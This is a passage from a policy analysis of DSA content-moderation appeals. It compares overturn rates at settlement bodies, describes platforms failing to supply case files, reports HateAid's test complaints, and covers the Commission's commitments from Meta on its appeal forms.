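Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the platforms were wrong. The 88% figure includes every missing file as a mistake. The 59% figure mostly reflects disputes about content that the platform left up, because platforms supplied the content far more often in those cases than in disputes about suspended accounts. A fairer estimate applies the result for each type of dispute to all decisions of that type.

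| Type of dispute | Decisions, including defaults | Overturned after review | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | About 3,200 | 63% | 2,020 |
| Content removed | About 1,800 | 52% | 940 |
| Account suspended | About 5,200 | 35% | 1,820 |
| Total | About 10,200 | | 4,780 (47%) |

This estimate has weaknesses too. The 35% is based on fewer than 150 cases, and the calculation assumes the content that platforms supplied was typical. If platforms held back the cases they expected to lose, the true rate is above 47%. The estimate also applies only to people who took a dispute to the centre.

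The defaults also cast doubt on the 85.5% figure in the platforms' own reports. Maynard suggests that it may be high because only strong cases get that far, or because platforms are too easy on themselves in internal review. Many of these users may also have won because the platform sent no file. The reporting template doesn't separate defaults from decisions on the merits, so the reports don't show which explanation is right.

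### Why the suspension cases failed

Account suspensions are the most common type of dispute at the centre, which had received more than 5,000 eligible ones by March 2026. To review a suspension, the centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. Meta provided it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram.

According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content, even though the user has supplied all the details the platform agreed would be enough to identify it. Sometimes they send something of little use, such as the short biography on the user's profile. They also sometimes argue that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21 of the DSA, which the centre disputes.

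If a platform really can't find the post that led it to suspend someone's account, that is a basic record-keeping failure, and its own reviewer may not have been able to check the suspension either. A challenge log would prevent this by storing the post, or a reference that still works, with the original decision.

A default decision does little for the user because the centre's decisions aren't binding. A platform that sends no file loses the case but can leave the account closed. The centre often doesn't learn whether the account was restored, and every week it receives messages from frustrated users who expected more. In Seattle, by contrast, missing records create a presumption against the company, and the city can order it to pay.

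Other settlement bodies have had similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the 2025 reports of five of them. In cases about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights, a body in Berlin, based 66% of its decisions on the fact that information was missing. It decided nearly all of these in the user's favor.

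Eder and colleagues also give practical reasons for poor cooperation. Some platforms can't trace a moderation decision from start to finish, so they struggle to assemble the file. In Austria, the settlement body RTR reported that a complicated registration process for platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. Hungary's body had a special interface for receiving files from the platform it dealt with most, but the interface had technical faults throughout the year.

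These reasons probably explain part of the problem, but companies dealing with the same body also differ greatly in how much they cooperate. User Rights measured how often content ended up as it had recommended, including cases in which it agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. The article was written by staff of User Rights, whose costs platforms have to cover, and Tremau, which sells moderation software. Both organisations have an interest in platforms taking part, although the figures come from published reports.

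Before ruling on a dispute, User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. At this stage, 35.8% of completed cases ended with the platform correcting its own decision. The platform's internal review had presumably missed something in many of these cases, though a platform may also give in to save time.

### HateAid's test complaints

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who suffer online abuse, tested how platforms treat complaints that ought to succeed, which the platforms' own figures can't show. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 items, such as threats and incitement to hatred, to five platforms. Lawyers checked each item first, a second person reviewed the assessment, and HateAid reported only content that was very likely illegal. When platforms refused to remove it, HateAid made 134 internal complaints and took 50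 cases to settlement bodies.

HateAid's *Rights without reach* reports that 24% of the internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

| Platform | Complaints successful in 2024 | Complaints successful in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 33% | 0% |
| TikTok | 19% | 0% |
| X | 18% | 21% |

YouTube is not in the table because HateAid could make only one complaint there. YouTube offered no complaint procedure for reported comments, and almost everything HateAid reported was a comment. Appeals Centre Europe notes that YouTube considers comments outside the DSA. In a transparency report, a missing procedure would look the same as a lack of complaints.

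Facebook answered HateAid's complaints much faster in 2025 than in 2024, but it also rejected a larger share of them. In 2024 it took more than a week to answer half of the complaints. In 2025 it answered 94% within three days and rejected nearly all of them. A regulator that measured only speed would have recorded a large improvement and missed the rise in rejections.

In 2024, TikTok decided 76% of the complaints in exactly 30 minutes. HateAid suspects that software made these decisions, which the DSA forbids. The pattern justifies asking TikTok for its review records, but it doesn't prove that software decided the complaints, because a system that sends out finished answers every half-hour could produce similar times. In the written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces this ban.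 The transparency reports give the Commission little help because the template's complaint rows don't record whether software made the decision.

HateAid warns that its results are not representative. It picked the content itself, and its lawyers rather than a court decided what was illegal. It tested only complaints about content that stayed up, so the results don't apply to people who lost a post or an account. The numbers are also small. If half of the 134 complaints fell in each year, successes dropped from about 16 to about 5. That is a larger drop than chance would normally produce, but the content and the mix of platforms may have changed between the years. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025. HateAid argues that this shouldn't matter, because the content it reported was illegal regardless of Meta's rules.

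The settlement bodies did not always do better. HateAid brought 50 cases to them and was still waiting for a decision in half after at least 90 days. ADROIT in Malta had decided none of eleven cases, and RTR had decided one of fourteen. When a body asked the platform to remove the content, the content disappeared in about two thirds of cases.

HateAid also found a discrepancy in the records of disputes against X. X reported that it had received no out-of-court disputes between October 2024 and March 2025, and its auditor, which also covered that period, found none to test. HateAid had brought two disputes against X in those months. RTR didn't forward one until much later, but ADROIT reported that it had passed the other to X within the period. Either X lost that dispute or left it out of its report, or ADROIT was wrong about sending it. A regulator should be able to find out which from the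 messages between ADROIT and X.

### Reading the figures together

| Evidence | Success rate | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard's tally of platform reports | 39% | Scale, and suspensions for complaining | Whether the reviews were right |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | 59% | An outsider's view of the decision | Users who never reached an outside body |
| Appeals Centre Europe, with defaults | 88% | How often platforms supply no content | Whether those users were right |
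| HateAid's internal complaints in 2025 | 7.2% | How platforms answer complaints that lawyers consider sound | Removed posts and closed accounts |

The 39% and 7.2% figures are compatible because they cover different sets of complaints. The platforms' total includes every type of complaint, even a shop's dispute over a product listing, while HateAid's complaints all concerned reported content that a platform had declined to remove. The template has a separate row for complaints like HateAid's. To check HateAid's results, a regulator should use that row for the same five platforms and then read a random sample of the files for the complaints it counts.

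### The missing text box at Meta

None of these rates shows what users could submit in an appeal. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* announced that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*, the appeal forms did not seem to let users explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Ireland's media regulator had passed on 97 complaints from the public for the investigation.

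On such a form, Kos could have asked for a review but would have had nowhere to put the telephone company's letter. Yet by Maynard's count, the large social platforms other than YouTube reversed between 30% and 46% of the decisions that users challenged in the same half-year. A platform can correct many obvious mistakes by looking at a post again, but it can't easily correct one that only the user's evidence would reveal, such as an error about who owns a page.

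Meta denied breaking the law. It told RTÉ that it had changed its reporting options and appeals process since the DSA came into force, and was confident that they met the requirements. The Commission never followed its preliminary finding with a final ruling on this point. Instead, it accepted commitments from Meta on 30 November 2026 and made them binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out.

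Facebook and Instagram users will be able to give their explanation in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission told the German news site netzpolitik.org that ending the case didn't mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough to overturn wrongful suspensions. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documents online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work software will do. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

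The first half-yearly reports covering the new forms should be those for January to June 2027, due by the end of August. If users' explanations make a difference, those reports should show Facebook and Instagram reversing more suspensions than before. The template doesn't separate complaints with attachments from those without, so the Commission would have to ask Meta for separate figures, and for a sample of the files to see whether anyone had opened them.
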